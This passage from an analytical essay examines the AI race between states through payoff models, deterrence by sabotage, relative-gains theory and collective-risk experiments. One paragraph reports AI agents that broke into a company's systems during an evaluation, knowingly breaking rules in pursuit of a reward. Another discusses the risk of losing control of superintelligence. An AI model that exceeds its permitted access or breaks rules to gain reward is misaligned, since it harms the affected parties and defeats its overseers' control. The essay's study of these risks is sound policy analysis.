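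These arguments show that a race is more dangerous than a mutual pause. It is harder to say whether a country adds danger by joining a race that its rival would run anyway. It probably does if it pressures the rival to hurry, or if its own project could fail separately. Aschenbrenner thinks that American racing could reduce the danger by creating a lead long enough to spend on safety. His argument depends on the rival being unable to catch up.

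### Would a lead be decisive?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman name two conditions for a decisive military advantage. AI must bring a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement, and it must be able to defeat nuclear deterrents.

It is also uncertain how large a lead a country would need to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Leads may be hard to extend, since each advance may need more computing power than the last, and followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs. But a leader could pull away if its AI systems find more efficient ways to build AI.

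Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. They think humans may be no more able to settle the question than gorillas would be to work out how humans might defeat them. But uncertainty doesn't remove the danger of losing, and states that only suspect their weapons are vulnerable may be quicker to use them in a crisis.

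The political scientist Jeffrey Ding challenges the idea that the inventor wins. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which Wellisz (2024) reviews in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, argues that countries have risen to the top by spreading general-purpose technologies such as electricity across the economy, not by dominating a few leading industries. Ding told China Leadership Monitor in 2024 that technologies have an impact only when they reach their users, and that nearly every sector can use a technology like electricity. He applies the same reasoning to AI in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). According to Lawfare, he also thinks China is worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest.

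If Ding is right, a country that built an advanced system a year after its rival could still gain more from it, and using the system in one country's hospitals and factories would not stop the other from using it too. However, people had to learn how to use electricity and rebuild their factories around it, whereas Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to do that work themselves, with robots building more robots. Some weapons would not need to spread through an economy either, since an AI that could shut down a rival's power grid might need to work only once.

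Ding's history is therefore better evidence about the next few years of AI than about superintelligence. It is also relevant to weapons that armies need in large numbers, such as drones, because a design has little military value until factories can mass-produce it. Slow progress in robotics would be a reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's timetable.

### Could the winner keep its lead?

Aschenbrenner himself warned that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could steal their algorithms, or even a finished AI, and concluded that the laboratories needed much better security. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies in 2025 had reached about the second or third of five security levels, and only the fifth can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

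Better security brings its own danger. In Katzke and Futerman's argument, rivals that can steal the technology will keep pace, and rivals that cannot steal it will have a reason to attack before it is finished. They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

* The rival does not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then it is not racing, and there is no need to race against it.
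* The rival does not know how far the project has come. This is unlikely, because a project of that size would show in its use of electricity, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers.
* The rival expects to win. But then the race is close, and there is no lead to spend on safety.

The argument works best if governments are fully informed and rational. A real government might worry enough to pay for its own AI programme but not enough to bomb someone else's. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely. A country could then race against a half-convinced rival without provoking an attack, as long as the rival did not become fully convinced too soon.

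Finally, an advantage belongs to a country only if people there control the AI. Katzke and Futerman think control would be hardest if progress were fast enough to produce a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues see signs of the problem in existing models, including the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation. That incident shows that AI systems can knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, but we can't infer from it how likely a superintelligence would be to escape control.

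### What winning and losing are worth

A government that cares most about its own survival may see conquest and human extinction as equally bad. Katzke and Futerman accept this view for the sake of argument, but contrast it with the physicist Arthur Compton's. Asked whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, Compton said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. People can outlive an occupation, though Aschenbrenner would reply that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end.

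In the earlier payoff model, the worse defeat is, the more a country must trust its rival before pausing. A worse defeat does not raise the risk at which a mutual pause becomes stable. If defeat were a loss of 90, as bad as a catastrophe, a country facing a 20% risk would have to be 80% sure that its rival would pause.

Victory may also be worth less than Aschenbrenner assumes. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could end the liberal democracy the race was supposed to protect, especially if the project was secret and hurried. Aschenbrenner hopes American checks and balances would hold.

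### Will the rival stop?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then lower two of its payoffs. They reduce the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. The table gives one country's payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as advocates see it | 4 | 2 |
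| Race, with the lower payoffs | 3 | 1 |

They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But even with the lower payoffs, racing is never worse than pausing, and it is better if the rival races. A country that could not influence its rival would still have every reason to race. (They ask readers to pay attention to the order of the numbers and not their size, and mention that the risks could be much worse than the table suggests.)

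The case for pausing therefore depends on how much a country's pause reduces the chance that its rival races. Suppose the rival is 90% likely to race if the country races. With the lower payoffs, the country does better by pausing if that lowers the chance below 60%. With the advocates' payoffs, the chance would have to fall below about 27%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect restraint to have an effect because racing convinces the other side that it has to race too, and because a country can offer a treaty with inspections and sanctions. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race whatever the country does. Tan models such a rival, so the disagreement is mainly about whether one exists.

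They argue that no such race had begun by mid-2025, noting that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved freely between countries and companies were publishing many of their best models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but this is not an independent judgment, because two of the three wrote the earlier paper. Paul Triolo adds in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no military links. He blames American talk of a decisive advantage for creating the race it describes, and warns that China might move against Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

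None of this guarantees that China will show restraint later. Aschenbrenner forecast that China would start racing once AI's power became clear, and a calm period before then cannot refute that. The evidence is stronger against the claim that the United States must race because China already is.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could let one state dominate the rest, but doubt that other states would allow anyone to build it. Every other state would be in danger whether or not the builder kept control of the AI. Rivals can therefore threaten to sabotage a project that aims at dominance, through anything from covert interference and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction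 of the nuclear age. They think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, and propose to stabilise it by making clear which steps would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what goes on inside them.

The threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. In the earlier payoff model, a country facing a 5% risk of catastrophe gains 5 by racing against a rival that pauses. If it would instead lose 5 when sabotaged successfully, the threat deters it from racing when sabotage is more than 50% likely to succeed.

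A commentary for the Lowy Institute argues that nuclear logic does not apply to AI because the first country to deploy it wins permanently. This is a reason to doubt that retaliation after deployment would work, but Hendrycks and colleagues rely on sabotage before deployment, which works only if rivals can recognise a dangerous project and stop it in time.

Critics doubt that sabotage can stop a rival from building superintelligence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their critique "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, so sabotage could delay superintelligence but not prevent it. As projects become better protected against cyberattacks, missile strikes might be the only option left, and a government that was wrong about what a data centre was doing could start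 a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

Some of these critics think the threat is too weak and others think it is too dangerous. Both could be right, because governments might usually ignore the threat and a frightened leader might still carry it out. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence, because it could buy time for safety research and because an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear war. They cannot say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race raises that risk more.

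### The premises that matter most

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the rival will not stop. If the rival might stop, a country has to compare racing with a mutual pause, and the size of the catastrophe matters. Even if the rival will not stop, the size is irrelevant only if the country's own racing adds no danger. Tan needs both conditions to show that a larger catastrophe deters nobody. Aschenbrenner does not need the second, since he thinks a long American lead would make the world safer, but he does need the lead to survive espionage and attack.

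How much the prize is worth depends on whether the winner gains a decisive and lasting advantage. If followers can catch up within months, even a country with a determined rival has less to gain from taking risks. Possible indicators of whether a lead would bring such an advantage include how long other companies take to match the best model, whether the leading laboratories can keep their models from being stolen, and how quickly new AI abilities turn into factory output and weapons. These indicators can only help estimate how likely a decisive advantage is, because nobody can observe one before it exists.

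Evidence about the rival is easier to get. If the Chinese government were racing to superintelligence, it would probably concentrate chips and money in a few projects, restrict its researchers' travel and stop companies from publishing their best models. American officials can look for these changes in China, and Chinese officials can look for them in the United States. If the United States started a crash programme because it believed China would never stop, it would give China a good reason not to stop.

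## National rank and relative gains

A country might want to lead in AI even if no lead could let it dominate the world. First place brings prestige, and a government may care how it compares with a rival as well as how its own people are doing. Both motives make the AI race more like a zero-sum game. How much more depends on what the government wants to lead in and how far it counts a rival's loss as its own gain.

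### First place as a positional good

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth* but never clearly defined it. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, uses Hirsch's examples to reconstruct a definition of positional goods as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least for some years. Nobody can produce more Old Masters, and a quiet suburb becomes less quiet with every new house. To get such a good, people usually have to outrank others in something else, such as money or qualifications. If a hundred people apply for three attractive jobs, the three best qualified get them, and there would still be only three jobs if all hundred studied for another year first.

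Most economists now use Robert Frank's definition, under which a good is positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. For many goods, this gives a different answer from the definition based on fixed supply. A beach, for example, is in fixed supply, but people enjoy it for its own sake. First place in any ranking, including AI, is positional under both definitions because there is only one first place and people value it for the comparison.

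Hirsch described competition for positional goods as a zero-sum game. As Tyssedal points out, this is exact only when the supply is completely fixed, because most suburbs have room for a few more houses. Even for first place, only the place itself is zero-sum. Suppose that North and South each value being first in AI at 10 and being second at 0, and that each can spend 4 on a crash programme. If only one spends, it comes first, and otherwise each has an even chance:

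| | South saves | South spends |
|---|---|---|
| **North saves** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **North spends** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

First place is worth 10 in every cell, but the payoffs total 10 if both save, 6 if only one spends and 2 if both spend. The contest is a prisoner's dilemma, although the prize is zero-sum. Hirsch's main complaint about positional competition was that it wastes effort people could save by coordinating.

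In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) argues that countries enter arms races because a country that falls behind its rival in weapons may lose its independence, while one that falls behind in living standards may only feel some discomfort. Each country therefore moves money from civilian uses to weapons, and neither ends up safer. Frank says there would be no arms race if countries cared equally about their relative position in both, because the appeal of more weapons would be offset by the pain of becoming relatively poorer. By this reasoning, a government that also wants to be first in health or income has less reason to put everything into AI.

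Frank used his argument to defend taxes on consumption. Kashdan and Klein replied in Econ Journal Watch that several of its assumptions were weak. They doubted, for instance, that winner-take-all markets are widespread or that people fail to find voluntary remedies. The argument may also apply less well to AI than to weapons, because weapons are of little use except against a rival, while a data centre built to win a race can also serve hospitals and factories. If the crash programme in the table produced domestic benefits worth 4, they would offset its cost, and two countries that both spent would be no worse off than two that both saved.

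An agreement to stop competing for rank may also leave somebody worse off. *Cardinal Sins?*, an economics paper on conspicuous consumption, finds that people who care about status spend more than is good for them as a group, but that the rich can be worse off under the spending pattern with the highest total welfare than under competition for status. Similarly, a country that is far ahead in AI may prefer competition to an agreement that would increase the two rivals' combined welfare.

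### What a country can lead in

"AI leadership" can mean rank in an index, a lead in capability, a share of global AI use, military power or influence over technical standards. These differ in how zero-sum they are.

A place in an index is the clearest zero-sum case, since no country can move up without another moving down. However, the order depends on choices made by whoever compiles the index. Imagine an index that marks countries out of 100:

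| | Research | Computing power | Use of AI | Average, equal weights | Average, use counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 | 90 | 50 | 76.7 | 70 |
| South | 80 | 60 | 80 | 73.3 | 75 |

North leads if the three subjects have equal weight, and South leads if use counts for half and the others for a quarter each. Changing the weights alone can therefore change which country leads. Both countries could also double their use of AI and benefit their citizens without either changing rank.

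Some scoring methods make even countries' scores look zero-sum. If an index gives 100 to the country with the most data centres and scores the others in proportion, a country with half as many gets 50. If the leader then doubles its number, the other country's score drops to 25, though it has as many data centres as before. A headline about that country's decline would reflect only how the index is calculated.

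A margin in capability is also zero-sum, because if North's best system is 10 points ahead of South's, South's is 10 points behind. Capability itself is not zero-sum, since both countries can improve by 20 points and leave the margin unchanged. A government that cares only about the margin would be as pleased to slow its rival by 10 points as to advance by 10, while one that wants better medicines would see no benefit in slowing its rival. Export controls and sabotage therefore make more sense for a government that wants a lead over its rival than for one that wants more capable systems.

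A country's share of the world's AI users is zero-sum, like a company's market share, although total use can grow. If Ding is right about electricity, this share matters less to a country than how widely its own economy uses AI.

Anything that raises North's chance of winning a war lowers South's, so military power is zero-sum in that respect. But both countries lose from a war, and both are worse off if new weapons leave so little time to react that a false alarm could start one. Equal additions to both arsenals leave the chances of victory unchanged and make both countries poorer.

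Choosing technical standards, such as rules for testing AI systems or connecting them to each other, is a mixed-motive game. Suppose a common standard is worth 3 to the country that designed it and 2 to the other, while separate, incompatible standards are worth 1 to each. Each country wants its own standard adopted but would rather use the other's than have no common standard.

A government that cares enough about the difference between 3 and 2 may instead prefer separate standards, which are worth only 1 but leave the two countries level. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over whether governments think this way.

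### Grieco and his critics

Realists in international relations theory think that cooperation between states is difficult because no authority above them can enforce their promises, a condition they call anarchy. Liberal institutionalists accept that anarchy makes cooperation harder, but think that international institutions can help states cooperate anyway. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) is a realist reply based on relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with what its partner gains.

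Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, explains and criticises the argument. In Grieco's view, a state's security rests on its strength compared with that of others, so its basic aim is to stop others from getting ahead. It will turn down or leave an arrangement that makes it much better off if it expects its partner to gain more. Grieco also put this in a formula. A state values a deal at

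own gain − c × (partner's gain − own gain),

where c measures how sensitive the state is to the gap. He thought that c is always above zero, even between allies.

Lieshout noticed that the formula is milder than the verbal rule. If a deal brings a state 25 and its partner 60, and c is 0.7, the state values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. This is positive, so the state accepts, although its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout concluded that the formula does not express what realists believe. One could also conclude that the verbal rule is too strong, since it implies that a state would give up any benefit, however large, to prevent the smallest gap.

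He also objected that Grieco ignored what happens to a state if there is no deal. A state that expects a common enemy to destroy it will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. The threat of a shared catastrophe could have the same effect, provided governments believe in it. By the same reasoning, a state that is content with the present situation will refuse even a deal in which it would gain more than its partner.

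Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, shifted the focus from what states want to the constraints they face. A state that cares only about its own welfare can still have reason to worry about a partner's gains if the partner could turn them into military force.

If a deal gives North 2 and South 5, and war is out of the question, North should accept. But if South's extra 3 would give it a 20% chance of conquering North, and North would lose 20 if conquered, the expected loss is 4 and North should refuse. If the chance is only 5%, the expected loss is 1 and North should accept. An observer who saw North refuse might think it resented South's success, when it only feared being conquered.

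On this account, concern for relative gains should be strong in areas of AI that militaries can use quickly and weak in areas such as medical research. It should be strongest among people who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, and weaker if both countries' nuclear weapons remain a reliable deterrent, since a lead in AI would then be harder to use.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but found that the effect weakens when there are more, because two states that cooperate both gain on all the others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that North cares only about its gain compared with the average gain of its rivals, and again considers the deal worth 2 to itself and 5 to South. If South is the only rival, North falls behind by 3 and refuses. If there are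 nine rivals, and the other eight get nothing, the rivals' average gain is about 0.6, so North gains 1.4 more than the average and accepts.

Having more countries in the system reduces concern about relative gains only if governments compare themselves with many others. Frank cites evidence that people care mostly about their rank among those close to them, and the same may be true of countries. An American official who compares the United States only with China is in the two-state case, however many other countries exist. Snidal himself allowed that relative gains may matter when a few states dominate the system. In AI, a third country may also be a danger, since two countries that pause together fall behind one that does not.

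Grieco, Powell and Snidal continued the argument in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case, and Snidal replied with another proof that did not need the disputed assumptions. Grieco thought more highly of Powell's model but said that it left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains. All three accepted that relative gains can matter, but they disagreed about when.

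### Counting the rival's loss as a gain

To calculate how relative gains affect the AI race, suppose each country values an outcome at its own payoff minus k times its rival's payoff. At k = 0 it ignores the rival's payoff, and at k = 1 it cares only about the difference between the two payoffs. Grieco's formula expresses the same preferences on another scale, with k = c/(1 + c), so c = 1 corresponds to k = 0.5 and c = 4 to k = 0.8. However large c is, k stays below 1.

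If the original payoffs are a and b, the new ones are a − kb and b − ka, which add up to

(1 − k)(a + b).

Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if both players care only about the difference between their payoffs, because one player's lead is always the other's deficit. This is true even of a stag hunt or a game in which both sides die. Someone who calls the AI race zero-sum may therefore be making a claim about what governments want rather than what AI can do.

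In the earlier race table, a country gets W for winning and −W for losing, and both countries get −D in a catastrophe. With the new values, winning is worth (1 + k)W, because the winner also enjoys the rival's defeat. A shared catastrophe is worth −(1 − k)D, because the rival's ruin is some consolation. Pausing is then the best reply to pausing when

p > (1 + k)W/((1 + k)W + (1 − k)D).

This formula and the figures below extend the race table and do not come from a published study. As before, W is 10 and D is 90.

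| k | Value of winning | Value of a shared catastrophe | Risk above which a mutual pause is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −90 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 12.5 | −67.5 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 15 | −45 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 18 | −18 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 19 | −9 | 68% |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | Never |

At k = 1, mutual catastrophe counts the same as peace because neither outcome puts one side ahead. Racing is the dominant strategy at every risk below 100%. Even at a 95% risk, a country would value racing at 1 and pausing at 0 if its rival paused.

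A moderate k can also turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 20%, this happens when k exceeds about 0.38. Below that level, a mutual pause remains stable but needs more trust. With k at 0.25, a country has to be 74% sure that its rival will pause, up from 44% with k at 0. A pause can fail even if only one country has a high k. If North's k is 1 and South's is 0, North races whatever South does, and South does best to race too.

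Goodwill has the opposite effect. A leader who gives some weight to the lives of people in the rival country has a negative k. At k = −0.25 the threshold falls from 10% to about 6%, because such a leader values winning less and counts some of the rival's dead as well as his own country's.

If losing has a payoff of −W because the winner might conquer the loser, the payoffs already include Powell's kind of concern, and adding k would count the same fear twice. The calculation needs a k above zero only if a government cares about its rival's losses for their own sake, or about rank itself.

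### Does anyone care only about the difference?

A government with a k of 1 would be indifferent between prosperity for both countries and the destruction of both. Realism does not imply this indifference, because it assumes that states try to survive, and a destroyed state has failed to survive even if its rival is destroyed too.

Using a single k also gives the same weight to delight in beating a rival, which is common, and comfort in a rival's death when one is dying oneself, which is stranger. If a country counts the rival's defeat fully, so that winning is worth 20, but takes no comfort from the rival's ruin, so that a catastrophe is still a loss of 90, a mutual pause is stable at any risk above 18%. In this example, pride in winning cannot raise the threshold above 18% unless victory is worth more than the rival's whole loss. The thresholds of 50% and above in the table all depend on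 comfort in shared destruction.

Frank's thought experiments give a rough idea of how much people care about how they compare with others. In one, they choose between a 4,000-square-foot house when others have 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house when others have 2,000. Most say they would take the smaller house. In the other, they choose between four weeks of holiday when others have six and two weeks when others have one. Most prefer four weeks, although others get more.

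If people value a house at its size minus k times the size of other people's houses, the usual answer about houses implies a k above 0.25. The usual answer about holidays implies a k below 0.4 by the same formula. One person could give both answers with a k of 0.3, which would put the threshold in the race table at 17%. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* includes a similar choice between earning $110,000 a year while others earn $200,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $85,000. By this formula, anyone with a k above about 0.09 would take the lower salary. The choices are hypothetical and people may not follow the formula, but the answer about holidays is hard to reconcile with a k of 1.

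People's behaviour also suggests that they care about rank. Frank cites a study in which women were 16 to 25 percent more likely to look for paid work if their sisters' husbands earned more than their own husbands. But people may want rank as a means to something else. Families that spend less on housing than their neighbours may have to send their children to worse schools, so some people who choose the relatively large house may want the school rather than the rank. The same is true of Powell's states if they want a lead only because falling behind is dangerous.

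Harming a rival at one's own expense is a more direct sign of a high k. In the experiment on the word "reject", described earlier, players could do this by refusing a share of the money, which left both players with nothing. Refusing £2 out of £10 costs the refuser £2 and the proposer £8, which is worthwhile for someone whose k is above 0.25. Someone with a k of 1 would refuse every offer below half. But people refused low offers less often when the button described refusal as reducing the proposer's payoff. That wording should not have put them off if they mainly wanted to hurt the proposer, so they were probably objecting to an unfair offer.

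*The Psychology of Negative-Sum Competition in Strategic Interactions* (Hsee, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people harmed each other for a small gain. Each of 104 Americans started with 100 cents and an anonymous partner. For 100 seconds, players could type a code as often as they liked, gaining 1 cent each time while their partner lost 2. If neither partner typed, both would keep their 100 cents. On average, players typed the code 42 times and ended with 42 cents less than they started with. Even the player who finished ahead in each pair usually ended with less than 100 cents.

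This looks like the behaviour of people who would rather win than be well off, and a player with a k of 1 would have valued each code at 3 cents. But each code also paid the person who typed it, so a player who thought only of his immediate gain would have typed it too. Hsee and colleagues attribute the behaviour to such shallow thinking. They support this with a later study of 308 people, in which advice to consider how the partner would respond lowered the average from 35 codes to 30.

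Slowing the game down had a larger effect. In another study, entering the code gave a player 2 points and reduced the partner's score by 20, and players could enter it up to 25 times. Those who could type at any speed entered it 20 times on average, while those who had one chance in each of 25 short rounds entered it 10 times. The payoffs were the same in both versions, so a fixed desire to beat the partner cannot explain the difference. The modest effect of the advice suggests that the players who kept typing may still have had some such desire.

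A ministry has months to consider a decision about AI, so it should be less prone to shallow thinking than someone typing under time pressure. If it still raced despite believing the risk was high, the cause would more likely be distrust or a wish to be ahead.

Thinking about rank may change behaviour. Davidai and Tepper report that people who see social status as zero-sum become more willing to use dominance tactics to gain it. The belief is correct for rankings, since one party can move up only if another moves down. If a government defines success in AI as being first, its rival's failure serves that goal as well as its own progress does, but the government could choose a different goal.

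## Experiments in which a loss is shared

In the race models, rivals may hold back because a disaster would hurt them all. Climate researchers have tested a similar idea with real money by asking a group to pay enough to prevent a disaster. If the group pays too little, every member may lose, including those who paid.

### The collective-risk dilemma

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the best-known game of this kind. Students played in groups of six, and each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, they all kept the money they had left. If it held less, they lost that money with a probability they knew from the start. The probability was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another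 ten and 10% for the last ten.

A fair share of the target is €20 each. The table compares what a player keeps if everyone pays this share with what a player can expect if nobody pays anything:

| Risk of losing everything | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

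When the risk of loss is 10%, a group does better on average by ignoring the target, so the failure of all ten groups to meet it doesn't show that people are bad at cooperating. At 50%, meeting the target and ignoring it are worth the same on average.

The result at 90% is more worrying, because half of the groups failed although success was worth five times as much to each member as a failure in which nobody paid. These groups fell only just short, which left their members worse off on average than if nobody had paid. If each member pays €19, the group collects €114, and each has a 10% chance of keeping €21, which is worth €2.10 on average. This is a mixed-motive game in Schelling's sense, because the players all want the group to reach the target, but each would like the others to pay for it. If five players pay €24 each, the sixth can pay nothing and keep €40.

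### Known and unknown thresholds

Milinski's students knew how much they had to pay. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players are unsure how bad the disaster would be, or how much it would take to prevent it. The 400 students, from the University of Magdeburg, played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost money. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. The instructions did not mention the climate.

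| Loss for each player | Chips needed | Average proposed target | Average number bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €15 | 150 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| €10 to €20 | 150 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| €15 | 100 to 200 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Where the table gives a range, a computerised wheel picked a number from it after the students had bought their chips. When the students knew the threshold, they nearly always cooperated. Both failures happened because one student bought far fewer chips than pledged. When they did not know the threshold, they proposed higher targets but bought about half as many chips. Only four of these 20 groups bought more than 100 chips, which gave them a 7% to 20% chance of avoiding the loss, and all four fell short of the threshold the wheel picked.

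The reason is what a player risks by buying one chip fewer. Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and is about to buy 150. A player who drops one of the expensive chips saves €0.95 (the €1 price less the €0.05 that the chip would have paid back) and loses €15 for certain. If the threshold could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200, and the group is about to buy 200, dropping a chip still saves €0.95 but raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs €0.15 on average. Every player has the same reason to drop a chip, and then another, even though each would end with €10 if everyone bought 20 chips and lose €4 if nobody bought any. The players are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma.

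Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. A loss of between €10 and €20 averages €15, and when the threshold is known, a player who buys one chip too few still causes the loss for certain. At these prices, any known loss above €5.25 makes it worthwhile for each player to buy 15 chips if the others do.

The size of the loss still matters when the threshold is uncertain, but it has to be large compared with the uncertainty. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of w chips and the loss is X, dropping a chip costs X/w on average. Full cooperation is stable when this is at least €0.95, or

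w ≤ X/0.95.

With a loss of €15, the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide. For a range of 100 chips, the loss would have to be at least €95.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction using five ranges with the same midpoint and 100 students for each. (Their results for the exact threshold and the widest range match those of 2012, so the two papers probably share these groups.)

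| Chips needed | Width of the range | Groups that bought enough to be safe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the third and fourth rows, every group suffered it. The change came between widths of 10 and 20, as the formula predicts. However, players at the larger widths still contributed, whereas purely selfish players would have contributed nothing. Many bought just the ten cheap chips. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people also cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

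Talking did not prevent the shared loss in groups with uncertain thresholds. Players told the experimenters afterwards that they had used their proposals and pledges to get others to contribute. Other kinds of communication may work better. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes an experiment in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, although genuine free riders ignored these messages.

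### The threshold for an AI catastrophe

Nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before its developers lose control of it, how much safety work would prevent that, or whether there is a sharp threshold. A company that skips a month of testing is in a position similar to that of a student who drops one chip from 200, because it gains a definite advantage over its rivals and adds an unknown, possibly small, amount to everyone's risk.

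The earlier race table leaves out this problem because countries in it can only race or pause. If racing carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, a country that breaks a mutual pause raises the risk from zero to 20% at once. A country that can cheat in small steps might add only a fraction of a percentage point with each step. An agreement to stop completely could therefore be easier to keep than an agreement to be careful, provided the countries can see whether others have stopped.

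Better estimates of the danger might help, but the benefit may not come gradually. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not help any group avoid the loss. But a larger loss makes cooperation stable over a wider range, and an AI catastrophe could be vastly worse than anything the rivals stand to gain. The experiments therefore do not show that uncertainty must prevent cooperation on AI. The outcome depends on how heavily governments and companies weigh the loss.

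Barrett and Dannenberg suggest adding a penalty that does not depend on where the threshold lies. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that do not take part. A country that loses more from such restrictions than it gains by free riding will want to join if it expects others to join too.

### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, designed a game to resemble AI development. They recruited people online, and 340 finished the experiment. Each played a company competing against another participant for "technological supremacy", under these rules:

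* In each round, both players choose Safe, which moves them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves them one and a half steps.
* Each player earns 1 point for a round if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
* After the fifth round, and after each later one, the game ends with a probability of 20%, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
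* The player with the most steps wins 100 points, worth £2. If they tie, each gets 50.
* A winner may suffer a setback and lose all the points from the race. The chance is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. The table shows how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on. It also shows the average points, calculated from the rules, for two players who always make the same choice.

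| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe, so choosing Unsafe was hardly reckless. At 60% and 90%, they do much worse, but a single Unsafe choice is still very tempting. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, one Unsafe choice wins the prize and adds a risk of only 10%, even when the maximum is 90%. The player averages 99 points instead of 59.

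Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, which the researchers added later, but the difference was not statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for players' age, sex and nationality and for partners' influence on each other.

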